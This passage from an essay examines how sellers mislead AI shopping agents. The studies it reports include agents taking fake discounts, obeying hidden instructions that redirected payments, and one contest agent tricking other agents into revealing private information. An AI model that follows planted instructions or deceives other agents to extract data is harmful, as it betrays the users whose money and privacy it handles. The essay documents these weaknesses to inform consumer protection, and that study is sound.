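A seller can exploit a buyer's agent by misleading it about the price, even if the agent doesn't reciprocate favours. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine AI models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models fell for a plainly fake offer 37% of the time, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. Invented discounts work on people partly because they look like favours. They evidently work on many models too, perhaps because a large discount looks like what the customer asked for.

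Other tests have found different weaknesses. In Shulman's experiments with agents built on OpenAI's Operator, "Buy Now" buttons and signs of a product's popularity swayed the agents, but warnings that stock was running out mostly didn't. Signs of popularity could lead an agent to choose the more expensive of two products with the same rating. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025) describes a Microsoft study in which agents strongly favoured whichever offer arrived first, giving a fast reply ten to 30 times the advantage of a better product. Attackers in that study redirected every payment made by two of OpenAI's models, and a small Alibaba model gave in to simple appeals to authority, but Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Some of these attacks used hidden instructions that would mean nothing to a human shopper, as did an agent in the MIT contest that tricked others into revealing private information.

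Even without an attacker, shopping agents make many mistakes. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that agents failed nearly half the time in a test by the payments company Visa. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Chatbots that only give advice can also send people to risky sites. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test with questions about some 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a site, 57% recommended shopping there and 9% warned against it.

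The customer can catch some of these errors by approving each purchase herself. She would notice the second snowboard and perhaps the fake deal. But if the seller's assistant can write to her before she approves, it can mention the floor plan, the three price cuts and the hour it has spent with her agent, and she is again under pressure to return the favor. Her agent would protect her better if it withheld the seller's messages and showed her only the product, the full price and what other shops charge.
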